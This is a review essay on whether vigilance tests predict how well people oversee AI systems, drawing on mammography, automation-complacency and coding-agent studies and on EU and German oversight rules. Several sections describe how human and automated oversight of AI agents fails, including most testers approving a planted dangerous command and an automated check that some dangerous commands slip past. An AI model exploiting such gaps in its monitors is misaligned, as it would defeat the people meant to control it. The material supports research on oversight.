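Many readers work through several batches without stopping. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the time of each decision in the trial data to track readers as they read scans from up to 200 women after a break of at least 20 minutes. They also included cancers found within three years of screening, so they could count misses as well as detections.

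After adjusting for the women's age and screening history, the estimated recall rate fell from 4.66 percent at the start of a batch to 3.69 percent at the 100th woman and 3.24 percent at the 200th. Average reading time fell from 74 seconds to 55. The same pattern appeared whichever end of the batch readers started from, so it was not caused by harder cases coming first. It also appeared among sessions of similar length. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates would amount to 28,400 unnecessary recalls.

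The 2024 paper found no significant vigilance decrement, but its estimate does not rule out a small one. Each additional five women multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. That compounds to about 8 percent lower odds over 200 women, with an interval from 21 percent lower to 3 percent higher.

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, a Norwegian study that the 2024 paper discusses, did find a significant decline. Among 610,104 women and 148 radiologists, detected cancers fell by 5 percent over the first 100 cases and false alarms by 19 percent. The English study estimated a fall of about 4 percent in detected cancers over 100 cases. The two estimates are therefore close, although only the Norwegian one was statistically significant. Both are consistent with readers becoming stricter and searching faster, with a small increase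 in missed cancers and a larger drop in false alarms.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers choose when to take breaks and read up to 200 women's mammograms without stopping. However, the English readers decided for themselves when to stop, as did the baggage screeners in Buser's field trial, so the results don't show what would happen if an employer required everyone to read 200 without a break.

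Breaks partly undo the shift in criterion. Readers recalled about 5 percent of women when they started after at least eight hours away from reading, and 4.7 percent when the count also included sessions after shorter breaks. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of seven readers at one English centre, found more recalls in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Readers may need time to adjust to how rare cancers are, much as Buser's baggage screeners took about 20 minutes to settle. If so, a short test would measure them when they are most willing to recall, and would overstate both their hits and their false alarms in the rest of the session.

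### Long days and long shifts

Mammogram readers in the English trial did no worse later in the day. With the two groups combined, they detected cancer in 0.85 percent of women in both the first batch of the day and later batches. But the median reader completed only two batches a day, a light load compared with a hospital shift.

The evidence from longer shifts is less reassuring. *Fatigue in radiology*, a 2019 review, describes a study in which ten trainee radiologists interpreted 8,062 images during shifts of more than ten hours. In the last two hours of a shift, senior doctors' final reports differed from the trainees' in a way that could affect the patient for 2 percent of images, compared with 1 percent earlier. An analysis of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies in longer shifts, under heavier workloads and towards the end of a shift.

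These studies did not assign doctors to shifts at random, and doctors may see different patients late in a shift as well as being more tired. The contrast with screening is still plausible, because a reader who can stop after an hour avoids the fatigue that builds up over an assigned shift. The trainees' reports still matched the final ones for most images, so an employer would need thousands of cases to tell which trainees tire most.

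### Test sets and minimum reading volumes

Mammogram readers in England must read scans from at least 5,000 women a year, compare their results with those of their peers, and take an annual test called PERFORMS, which consists of difficult mammograms with known answers. The test lets examiners compare readers on identical cases, which ordinary work does not.

High scores on such tests do not guarantee good results in the clinic. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that performance in experiments does not reflect performance in practice, a gap radiologists call the laboratory effect. The 2019 fatigue review describes the relationship as variable. Readers taking a test know that nobody will suffer if they miss a cancer and that the set contains far more cancers than a normal day's work. Either fact could change their criterion for calling an image suspicious, even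 if their skill stayed the same.

Part of the mismatch must also come from the clinical record, because a year's work contains few cancers. About 1 percent of the women in the English data had a cancer that screening found or that appeared within three years, so a reader who meets the minimum of 5,000 cases a year sees about 50 women with cancer. If that reader's true hit rate is 80 percent, the rate measured over the year could easily be anywhere from 69 to 91 percent. If true hit rates have a standard deviation of 5 points between readers, the reliability of one year's figure is only about .44, and even a perfect test would correlate no more than .66 with it.

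A high minimum volume thus makes a poor reader easier to identify, whether or not practice improves their reading. A manager can judge recall rates much sooner. After 5,000 cases, chance would usually move a recall rate of 4.5 percent by less than 0.6 percentage points, so a year is enough to tell whether a reader recalls unusually many women.

In the 1990s, the American College of Radiology recommended only 480 mammograms a year, according to Howard. At US rates of screen-detected and missed cancers, a radiologist who read that many would see two or three women with cancer a year. That is too few for an audit to measure the radiologist's hit rate, and it gives the radiologist few chances to learn from a cancer case. Self-assessment can't replace an audit. UChicago Medicine's *Ability to read mammograms varies widely* reports that some general radiologists who rated their skills as advanced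 scored lower on a test than others who called themselves novices.

It is less clear that reading more mammograms improves accuracy. Yearly volume did not affect performance in the study of diagnostic mammograms that MDedge describes. Years of practice may mainly reduce false alarms. In a study of 24 radiologists by Joann Elmore and colleagues, recently trained radiologists raised two to four times as many false alarms as older ones, according to AHRQ's summary, *Community radiologists vary widely in how they interpret the same screening mammograms*.

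Readers also adapt to local expectations. Chen, Gale and colleagues (2011) point out in *Cross-Atlantic differences in reading the same breast screening cases* that American radiologists typically read fewer mammograms than British ones and recall more women. In each round of screening, false alarms affect 9.3 percent of women in the United States and 3.3 percent in the United Kingdom. A pass mark based on hit rate alone would favour American readers.

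### Reading with AI

Double reading limits the harm from any one reader's misses, but how much it helps depends on which radiologists are paired. Beam, Sullivan and Layde (1996), in *Effect of human variability on independent double reading in screening mammography*, formed 131 pairs of radiologists to show how widely the gains and losses vary. A second reader who notices different abnormalities can catch more of the first reader's misses, but usually adds false alarms too. Screening programmes can now give part of the second reader's job to AI.

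*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and also helped them detect cancers.

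| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The hit rate rose with no increase in false alarms, so the AI-supported system was better at telling cancer from healthy tissue and did not just apply a lower threshold for recall. It also reduced the radiologists' workload. The difference in the rate of cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial's main aim was to show that AI did not raise this rate by more than 20 percent, and the confidence interval narrowly excluded an increase that large.

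The rates imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared there between screenings. Many of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next round. Finding them early may still help some women, but the improvement in hit rate overstates the number of dangerous misses that AI prevented. The trial compared whole systems, so its results don't show which radiologists became better or worse.

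Radiologists respond differently to AI. In one experiment, 140 radiologists each estimated the probability of 15 conditions in 60 patients from chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's predictions. The error was the distance between an estimate and the correct probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, individual radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. AI reduced one radiologist's error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3.

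Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI. Nor did accuracy without AI, once the researchers used separate cases to measure each radiologist's skill and benefit. When the same cases are used for both, the weakest readers appear to gain the most, because a radiologist who does badly on some cases through bad luck will tend to do better when reading them again, with or without AI.

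Accuracy without AI predicted accuracy with it, so an employer who wants the most accurate team can reasonably choose the best unaided readers. But someone who wants to know whether a particular radiologist should use the AI has to test that person with it on realistic cases.

No independent team appears to have repeated this analysis. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), from the same research group, found in an experiment with 140 radiologists that AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. Giving them more weight would not always have helped. AI predictions within 20 points of the correct probability reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average, while predictions more than 80 points out increased it by 17. Such large AI errors were rare,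 but the radiologists did not reliably recognise them. The radiologists were told when they were seeing an AI prediction and had time to consider it, so their difficulty was in judging the prediction rather than staying alert for it.

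## Whether vigilance is what overseers of AI lack

If overseers of AI agents fail the way the radiologists did, by misjudging things they had time to consider, employers who hire for vigilance are testing for the wrong ability.

### Three ways to miss an error

An overseer can miss an AI error by not attending, for example during a lapse while the failure is on the screen. An overseer who is attending can trust the system and accept the output without checking it. And one who does check can fail to recognise that anything is wrong. Detecting the error means getting past all three obstacles, so

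chance of detection = chance of attending × chance of checking, if attending × chance of recognising the error, if checking

Suppose these chances are .9, .7 and .6. The table shows what happens to detection when one of them changes.

| Situation | Attending | Checking | Recognising | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | .9 | .7 | .6 | .38 |
| Perfect attention | 1.0 | .7 | .6 | .42 |
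| Better recognition | .9 | .7 | .8 | .50 |
| Poor attention | .5 | .7 | .6 | .21 |

These figures are illustrative and do not come from a real oversight job, but they show that the value of better attention depends on how much attention is missing. Perfect attention would raise detection by only four percentage points for an overseer who already attends to 90 percent of errors. It would double detection, from .21 to .42, for one who attends to half of them, perhaps because the shift is long and quiet.

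A hiring test's value also depends on how much people differ at each step. Suppose overseers' chances of attending have a standard deviation of .05, their chances at each of the other two steps have a standard deviation of .15, and the three vary independently. A perfect measure of attending would then correlate only .16 with detection, compared with .74 for a perfect measure of recognising errors.

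In practice the three steps are related, since a tired overseer may also check less. Overseers also need more than the ability to recognise an error. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an account by Sterz and colleagues in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which fatigue or alcohol would undermine) and the motivation to do the job properly. A vigilance test is relevant mainly to self-control.

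### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

The classic evidence that people stop checking a machine that usually works comes from flight simulation. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three tasks at once. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while an automated system watched four gauges for them.

Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the automation caught one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. The researchers told participants that the automation was not completely reliable, but told them to focus on the other two tasks.

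For one group, the automation caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the other group, it alternated between the two levels. Participants worked through 12 blocks over four sessions. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in every later one. After the fourth block, the group with changing reliability caught more than 80 percent of the faults that the automation missed, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off without warning for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

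Both groups had detected faults equally well when they watched the gauges without automation, so their ability to see faults does not explain the difference. More surprisingly, people whose automation caught 14 faults per block did no worse than those whose automation caught 9, even though the first group had only two faults left to find rather than seven. The subgroups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the steadiness of the automation mattered more here than how rarely it failed.

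*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gives a fuller account, covering two experiments with 40 people. The difference in fault detection between automation of constant and changing reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, participants detected faults very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed. Complacency in these experiments therefore appeared only when participants had other tasks to do. An overseer who only watches one agent may be less prone to it than a programmer who supervises an agent while writing other code.

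Extrapolating from these results to modern AI takes some caution. Even the better automation missed one fault in eight, so participants encountered two failures every ten minutes, whereas an overseer of a good AI system might go days without one.

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a decision aid when it is wrong.

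The researchers who ran the gauge experiments developed a questionnaire to measure a person's "complacency potential", which an employer might hope to use to find complacent people. There is little evidence for using such questionnaires in hiring. In a sample of 24 people, scores would have to correlate at least .40 with detection to be distinguishable from chance. DLR's researchers found no sign that more trusting applicants monitored less well. A change in the automation's behaviour was enough to turn poor monitors into good ones, so a questionnaire about the person leaves out a large part of the cause of poor monitoring.

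### Approving an agent's requests

AI agents that ask permission leave a record of how people supervise them. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

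Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. The rejected plans show that the same users push back when they have something substantial to judge.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent. The testers knew they were being assessed, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

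That fall looks like a vigilance decrement, but it accounts for only a small part of the problem. About 83 percent of testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few requests. If rest breaks or better selection had prevented the whole decline, testers would still have refused only about one dangerous command in six.

The decline also may not have happened within individual testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through more than 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. One command per person also can't show whether a tester failed to read it, trusted the agent or did not understand the danger. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose.

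Anthropic published these results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The check let 116 through, and testers refused six of those. If their misses had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have refused about 16. The commands that got past the check were evidently harder for people to spot too, so human approval added less as a second safeguard than its low success rate would suggest.

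Many users have stopped answering permission requests one by one. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with these requests turned off. An earlier Anthropic study, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9 percent of steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

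This may be a sensible way to divide the work. But the agent used to tell the overseer when to look, and now nothing does, which makes the job much more like Mackworth's clock test.

### Reviewing an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people who could take as long as they liked. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short or when the system had been doing well. Some did this deliberately, while others realised only afterwards, including one who found that an AI had cited a nonexistent article. Several had kept up a long exchange with an AI, approving steps and asking for fixes, without thinking about the content.

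In the experiment that followed, 36 people each had a coding agent write six short Python functions. Two were correct, two had a defect and failed the supplied tests, and two had a silent defect but passed the tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. In one task, a billing program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

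Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts. The table shows what went wrong in the other 43.

| Where the attempt failed | Attempts |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the supplied tests | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checks for a plausible problem other than the actual defect | 5 |
| A check exposed the defect, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 |
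| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 33 of the 43 failures, participants made some extra check and still did not recognise the defect. But not checking is hard to separate from not recognising, because asking the agent to check its own code takes almost no effort, and someone who trusts the agent might do it as a formality. If all 23 general checks count as failures to check properly, then weak checking explains 29 failures and weak recognition explains 10. Lapses of attention do not appear to be the main cause under either way of counting.

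But lapses in attention were unlikely to affect the results of this experiment. The code stayed on the screen, a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and even the attempts in which people found the defect took an average of only 11 minutes. The experiment shows how people miss errors when they are awake and involved, but it didn't test how they do in the fifth hour of reviewing code that is nearly always right.

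Participants who knew the work better fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners in Python fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The correlation between skill and success was .34, but participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and seven advanced. Experience with AI agents was unrelated to success.

Confidence was a poor guide to success, since participants rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed attempts. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only for comparing one person's tasks. People rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they had spent longer than usual, but those who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others, so an employer could not use these ratings to rank applicants.

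The results also allow a rough estimate of how consistent people were. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. The published totals imply that six fixed both and 13 fixed neither, which gives a correlation of only .11 between fixing the first defect and fixing the second. With 35 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.2 to .4, and large differences in difficulty between tasks lower the estimate (success rates ran from 8 to 75 percent). If the correlation is .11, an employer would need to test each person on more than 30 defects to rank reviewers with a reliability of .80.

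After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and in the second round they fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent. They made extra checks no more often than before, but more of those checks led them to recognise the defect. Practice may account for some of the gain. An obvious failure may also have briefly sharpened people's checking. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though those 11 cases came from just six people.

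Checking everything can be impractical. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, 12 participants had 20 minutes to verify an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer that the AI tended to mark wrongly. The second approach requires knowing which kinds those are.

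### Arguments about tired reviewers

Several recent papers propose ways to allow for fatigue in AI oversight, but readers can easily mistake their assumptions for findings. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes software that considers a human reviewer's fatigue when deciding which of an agent's actions to refer to them. Turan argues that referring too few actions lets dangerous ones through, while referring too many wears the reviewer out.

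These calculations use a formula for the reviewer's detection rate. The rate is 100 percent until the reviewer has made a set number of reviews, called the capacity, and then falls by two percentage points with each further review to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, it reaches that minimum at the 65th review. Turan applied the formula to 125 possible agent actions. Referring 64 percent of them to the reviewer let through 42 percent of the dangerous ones, and referring all of them let through 57 percent.

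Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and calls for a study of real reviewers to measure the curve. The paper's three reviewers, who agreed only moderately on which actions were risky, were language models playing different characters. Anthropic's experiment suggests that the assumed curve starts much too high. Its human testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous actions when fresh, which is less than the 20 percent that Turan's reviewer catches when exhausted.

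Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose estimating the cognitive load on a submarine's cyber-defence operator from data the vessel already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby ships and how often it manoeuvres. Software would hold back minor alerts when the operator is busy. They describe their central claim, that these data predict how well someone reviews alerts, as a hypothesis.

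Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight needs. People who let an agent do the work get less practice at it and gradually lose the knowledge to judge it. The paper recommends training staff to recognise fatigue, rotating them and preserving their skills in the underlying work. The argument is based on research into automation and other uses of AI, and the paper includes no new measurements of overseers. If the argument is right, overseers would become less likely to recognise errors over months in the job, and no vigilance test given at hiring would reveal that decline.

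### Why motivation costs more as errors become rarer

A capable and well-rested overseer may still decide that checking is not worth the effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by two of the school's professors, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As AI errors become rarer, a worker who accepts everything is right more often, so an employer has to pay more to make careful checking worthwhile. A firm may do better with a less reliable system that keeps its staff engaged.

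Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. Suppose an AI system gets a fraction p of items wrong, and a worker chooses what share e of those errors to catch. Catching more takes more effort, which costs the worker e²/2 dollars per item. The employer cannot see the effort, so it pays R dollars for each item that ends up correct. The worker's expected gain is

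R × (1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

which is greatest when e = Rp. To have the worker catch 80 percent of errors, the employer must therefore pay .8/p dollars per correct item. That is $8 if the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, $80 if it is wrong 1 percent of the time and $800 if it is wrong 0.1 percent of the time. The effort itself costs the worker only 32 cents.

Yin and colleagues show that with more elaborate pay schemes, the necessary payment may grow much more slowly than 1/p as p approaches zero, but that it still grows without limit under any scheme based only on the accuracy of the finished work.

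Their solution is to plant errors, as airports do with artificial threats, and pay a bonus for each one the worker corrects. If 5 percent of items contain a planted error and the bonus is $16, the worker in this example again chooses to catch 80 percent of errors. The bonuses cost the employer an average of 64 cents per item, however reliable the AI is. The scheme works only if workers cannot tell planted errors from real ones without checking. It would also make errors more common, which may help attention as well as motivation.

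All of this is theory, supported by simulations of workers who care only about pay and effort and whom the employer cannot fine. Real overseers may also fear dismissal, take pride in their work or worry about the people an error would harm, as mammogram readers do. But some experiments support the premise that people try less when AI seems reliable. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people reduced their effort when the AI's prediction had high confidence. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job applications. According to that account, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

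Such a loss of effort would not show up in a selection test, which measures maximum rather than typical performance.

### The case for using vigilance tests

None of the studies reviewed here compared people's scores on a vigilance test with how well they oversaw an AI system, so we have to infer from related work whether the tests would predict how well someone oversees AI.

One reason to think overseers lack vigilance is that complacency seems to be partly a problem of attention. It disappeared in the gauge experiments when participants had nothing else to do, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention a central role in both complacency and automation bias. People who are better at controlling their attention might keep returning to the gauges when other work competes for it. DLR's results fit this idea, since applicants who monitored well also tended to do well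 on its attention tests.

Attention may also be scarcer in real oversight than in short experiments. If fading attention explains why the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands later on, their chance of being attentive after 50 requests was less than a third of what it had been at the start. Someone who resisted that decline would be worth hiring. Agents also increasingly run for long periods without asking for approval. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists real-time monitoring as one of three main oversight practices, along with auditing finished work and steering the agent. Monitoring involves the long, uneventful waits that vigilance tests imitate. People who monitor a simulated, partly automated car detect fewer hazards as a 40-minute drive goes on.

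Finally, the three chances multiply, so better attention raises the chance of detection whatever the other two are. Attention is also the only one of the three that an employer can test without building a new test for every kind of AI system.

### The case against

Vigilance scores predict performance on similar tasks much better than on dissimilar ones, and judging whether a billing program handles refunds has very little in common with the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT). In the one experiment that traced step by step how people missed an agent's errors, most failures came after the participant had started checking, and programming skill predicted success.

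The situation also seems to matter more than the person. Changing the automation's reliability from constant to variable greatly changed how well people monitored it. After programmers were shown their earlier mistakes, the share of defects they fixed nearly doubled. But a programmer's performance on one silent defect did little to predict their performance on the next. If people detect errors that inconsistently, no test taken beforehand can accurately predict how many of a small number of errors they will catch.

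An overseer who approves everything after a thousand harmless requests may be very good at paying attention but have no reason to do so, which further weakens the case that overseers lack the ability to stay vigilant.

This second argument is better supported for people who approve requests or review finished work. Their employers would probably gain more from testing whether applicants can recognise the system's typical errors, and from planting such errors in the work, than from testing vigilance. The question is still open for people who monitor a live system over long shifts, because the experiments on AI agents have not included long watches with rare failures.

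To settle this question, researchers would need to test overseers on both vigilance and job knowledge, then measure how many planted errors they catch over several months. If the true correlation between vigilance and detection were .16, as in the illustration above, the study would need about 300 overseers to have a good chance of finding it, and each overseer would have to be given enough planted errors to produce a reliable score.

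## What a certificate for AI overseers could attest

Employers can't wait for such a study, because European law will soon require them to assign competent people to oversee some AI systems. A certificate would be a convenient way to show that they have done so, but it is hard to write one that is both true and useful.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. High-risk systems include AI used to evaluate job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and safety components in road traffic and energy supply. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, can also count. Ordinary coding agents are not on the list, so these rules would not cover most of the work in the recent experiments on AI agents.

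*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online copy as at 27 July 2026, requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

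Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, companies that use a high-risk system have their own duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The 2026 amendments left the wording of this duty unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

Neither article mentions sleep, breaks, shift length or how long a person can keep watch. An employer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough staff to allow breaks, and a court might agree. The articles also don't define competence or require anyone to hold a certificate.

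These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The Omnibus also weakened companies' duty to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Companies must now support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The duty to assign competent overseers has no such exemption, so a company may still have to defend its choice of each overseer.

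### Technical standards

Technical standards could eventually define competence more precisely. The European draft prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, was still in development in December 2025, and the international draft ISO/IEC CD 42105 was in development earlier that year.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether a company complies. In a checklist audit, an auditor confirms, for example, that each overseer is trained and that the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while an examiner counts how many bad outputs they catch.

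A checklist is inexpensive, but a company could pass it even if its overseers caught nothing. An empirical test provides evidence of how well overseers perform, but it takes expertise to run, the results may not carry over to another setting, and an update to the AI may make them obsolete. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two. They mention a maximum duration for oversight tasks as one possible checklist item, which would be the easiest way to address alertness in a standard.

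Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published more specific, non-binding advice. AESIA (2025) recommends assessing overseers after training and giving the system a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs. In one example, a system that controls an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice the mistake and enter the right dose.

AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a forced error in live use could cause harm. But doctors who know they are in a test environment will probably check more carefully than usual. The maker of an AI agent could instead test overseers during live work, as airports do, by planting requests that have no effect if the overseer approves them.

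The same guide generally recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. Anthropic's experiment used a very similar arrangement, and most testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so a company could follow the advice exactly and still have very weak oversight.

### German rules for driverless vehicles

Germany already regulates the people who supervise driverless vehicles, known as technical supervisors. They must be able to deactivate a vehicle's autonomous driving function or approve a manoeuvre, but they do not drive.

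Gesetze im Internet's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), most recently amended in May 2026, requires an autonomous vehicle's keeper to submit the supervisor's criminal record check, driving licence details and record of traffic offences before the vehicle can operate in a particular area. The keeper must also declare that it meets the ordinance's staffing requirements. None of these documents shows how well the supervisor can keep watch.

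The debate about supervisors' qualifications also concerned knowledge. A draft of the ordinance required supervisors to have a degree or a state technician's qualification in engineering or another technical field. Bitkom's *Stellungnahme AFGBV* (2022), a response from the digital industry's trade association, argued that operators of large fleets need to divide up the work and that support staff do not need such qualifications. An engineering degree is good evidence that a supervisor can understand a fault, but not that they will notice one during a night shift.

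People who drive vehicles by remote control must meet a standard closer to alertness. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025) requires them to be at least 21, to have held a driving licence for three years, and to meet the physical and mental fitness requirements for drivers who carry passengers. Their training covers workload and awareness of the traffic situation. However, a remote driver is always occupied, unlike a supervisor who waits for a fault.

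The remote-driving ordinance also requires the keeper to have independent researchers study how the work affects the drivers. The keeper must submit annual interim reports and a final report after three years. If regulators imposed a similar condition on the first large AI oversight centres, they could get the missing evidence on whether vigilance tests predict performance.

### The gain from screening

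Until that evidence exists, employers can at least calculate how much a vigilance test would help at different levels of validity. If scores and performance follow bell curves,

expected gain = validity × (height of the normal curve at the cut-off / share hired)

The fraction is the average test score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant. Multiplying it by the test's validity converts it into standard deviations of job performance.

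| Applicants hired | Gain at a validity of .2 | Gain at a validity of .5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Top quarter | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Top tenth | 0.35 | 0.88 |

The 2014 battlefield battery reached a validity of about .5 or more, but the task it predicted was similar to the test and done on the same day. A validity of .2 is more realistic when the job has little in common with the test.

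Suppose overseers catch 80 percent of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between people. Hiring the top quarter of scorers on a screening test would raise average detection to 81.3 percent if the test's validity were .2 and to 83.2 percent if it were .5. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the figures would be 82.5 and 86.4 percent.

A vigilance test adds even less when the employer already has a better test. Suppose a test of how well applicants recognise the system's typical errors has a validity of .5, a vigilance test has a validity of .2, and their scores are uncorrelated. Their best combination has a validity of √(.5² + .2²), or .54. Hiring the top quarter on the combined score would give a gain of 0.68 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 from the recognition test alone. The vigilance test would add more in a job of long, quiet watches, where its validity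 might be higher.

### Certificates for the wrong people

An average gain is enough to justify screening, but a certificate makes a claim about one person. If a certifying body passes everyone who scores above the median,

share of those who pass but perform below the median = 1/2 − arcsin(validity) / π

with the angle in radians. At a validity of .5, this is exactly one third. At .2 it is 44 percent, not much better than tossing a coin. To reduce it to one in ten, the test would need a validity of .95.

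A certifying body might aim only to exclude the worst tenth of overseers, and so fail the lowest tenth of scorers. At a validity of .5, about 32 percent of the people who fail would belong to the worst tenth. The other 68 percent would lose a job they could have done adequately, and 68 percent of the worst overseers would still be certified.

Raising the pass mark would exclude more of the weak overseers but also more of the good ones. That may be acceptable in hiring, where the employer has to reject most applicants anyway. It is harder to justify for a certificate that people need in order to work at all.

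### A second reviewer

An employer can have two people check the same output instead of choosing one overseer more carefully. If each catches 80 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent, so together they catch 96 percent.

In practice, some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose that neither reviewer can recognise a share b of the errors and that they miss the rest independently. To catch 80 percent overall, each must miss a share q = 1 − .8 / (1 − b) of the errors they could recognise. Then

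share of errors both miss = b + (1 − b) × q²

| Errors nobody on the team can recognise | Two reviewers catch | Three reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% |
| 5% | 93% | 95% |
| 10% | 89% | 90% |
| 15% | 85% | 85% |

If reviewers share a blind spot of 10 percent, the second reviewer still adds nine points, but a third adds only one. The employer would gain more from a colleague with different training, who might recognise some of the errors the first two cannot. An automated check can also serve as the second reviewer, although the dangerous commands that got past Anthropic's check were also harder for people to spot.

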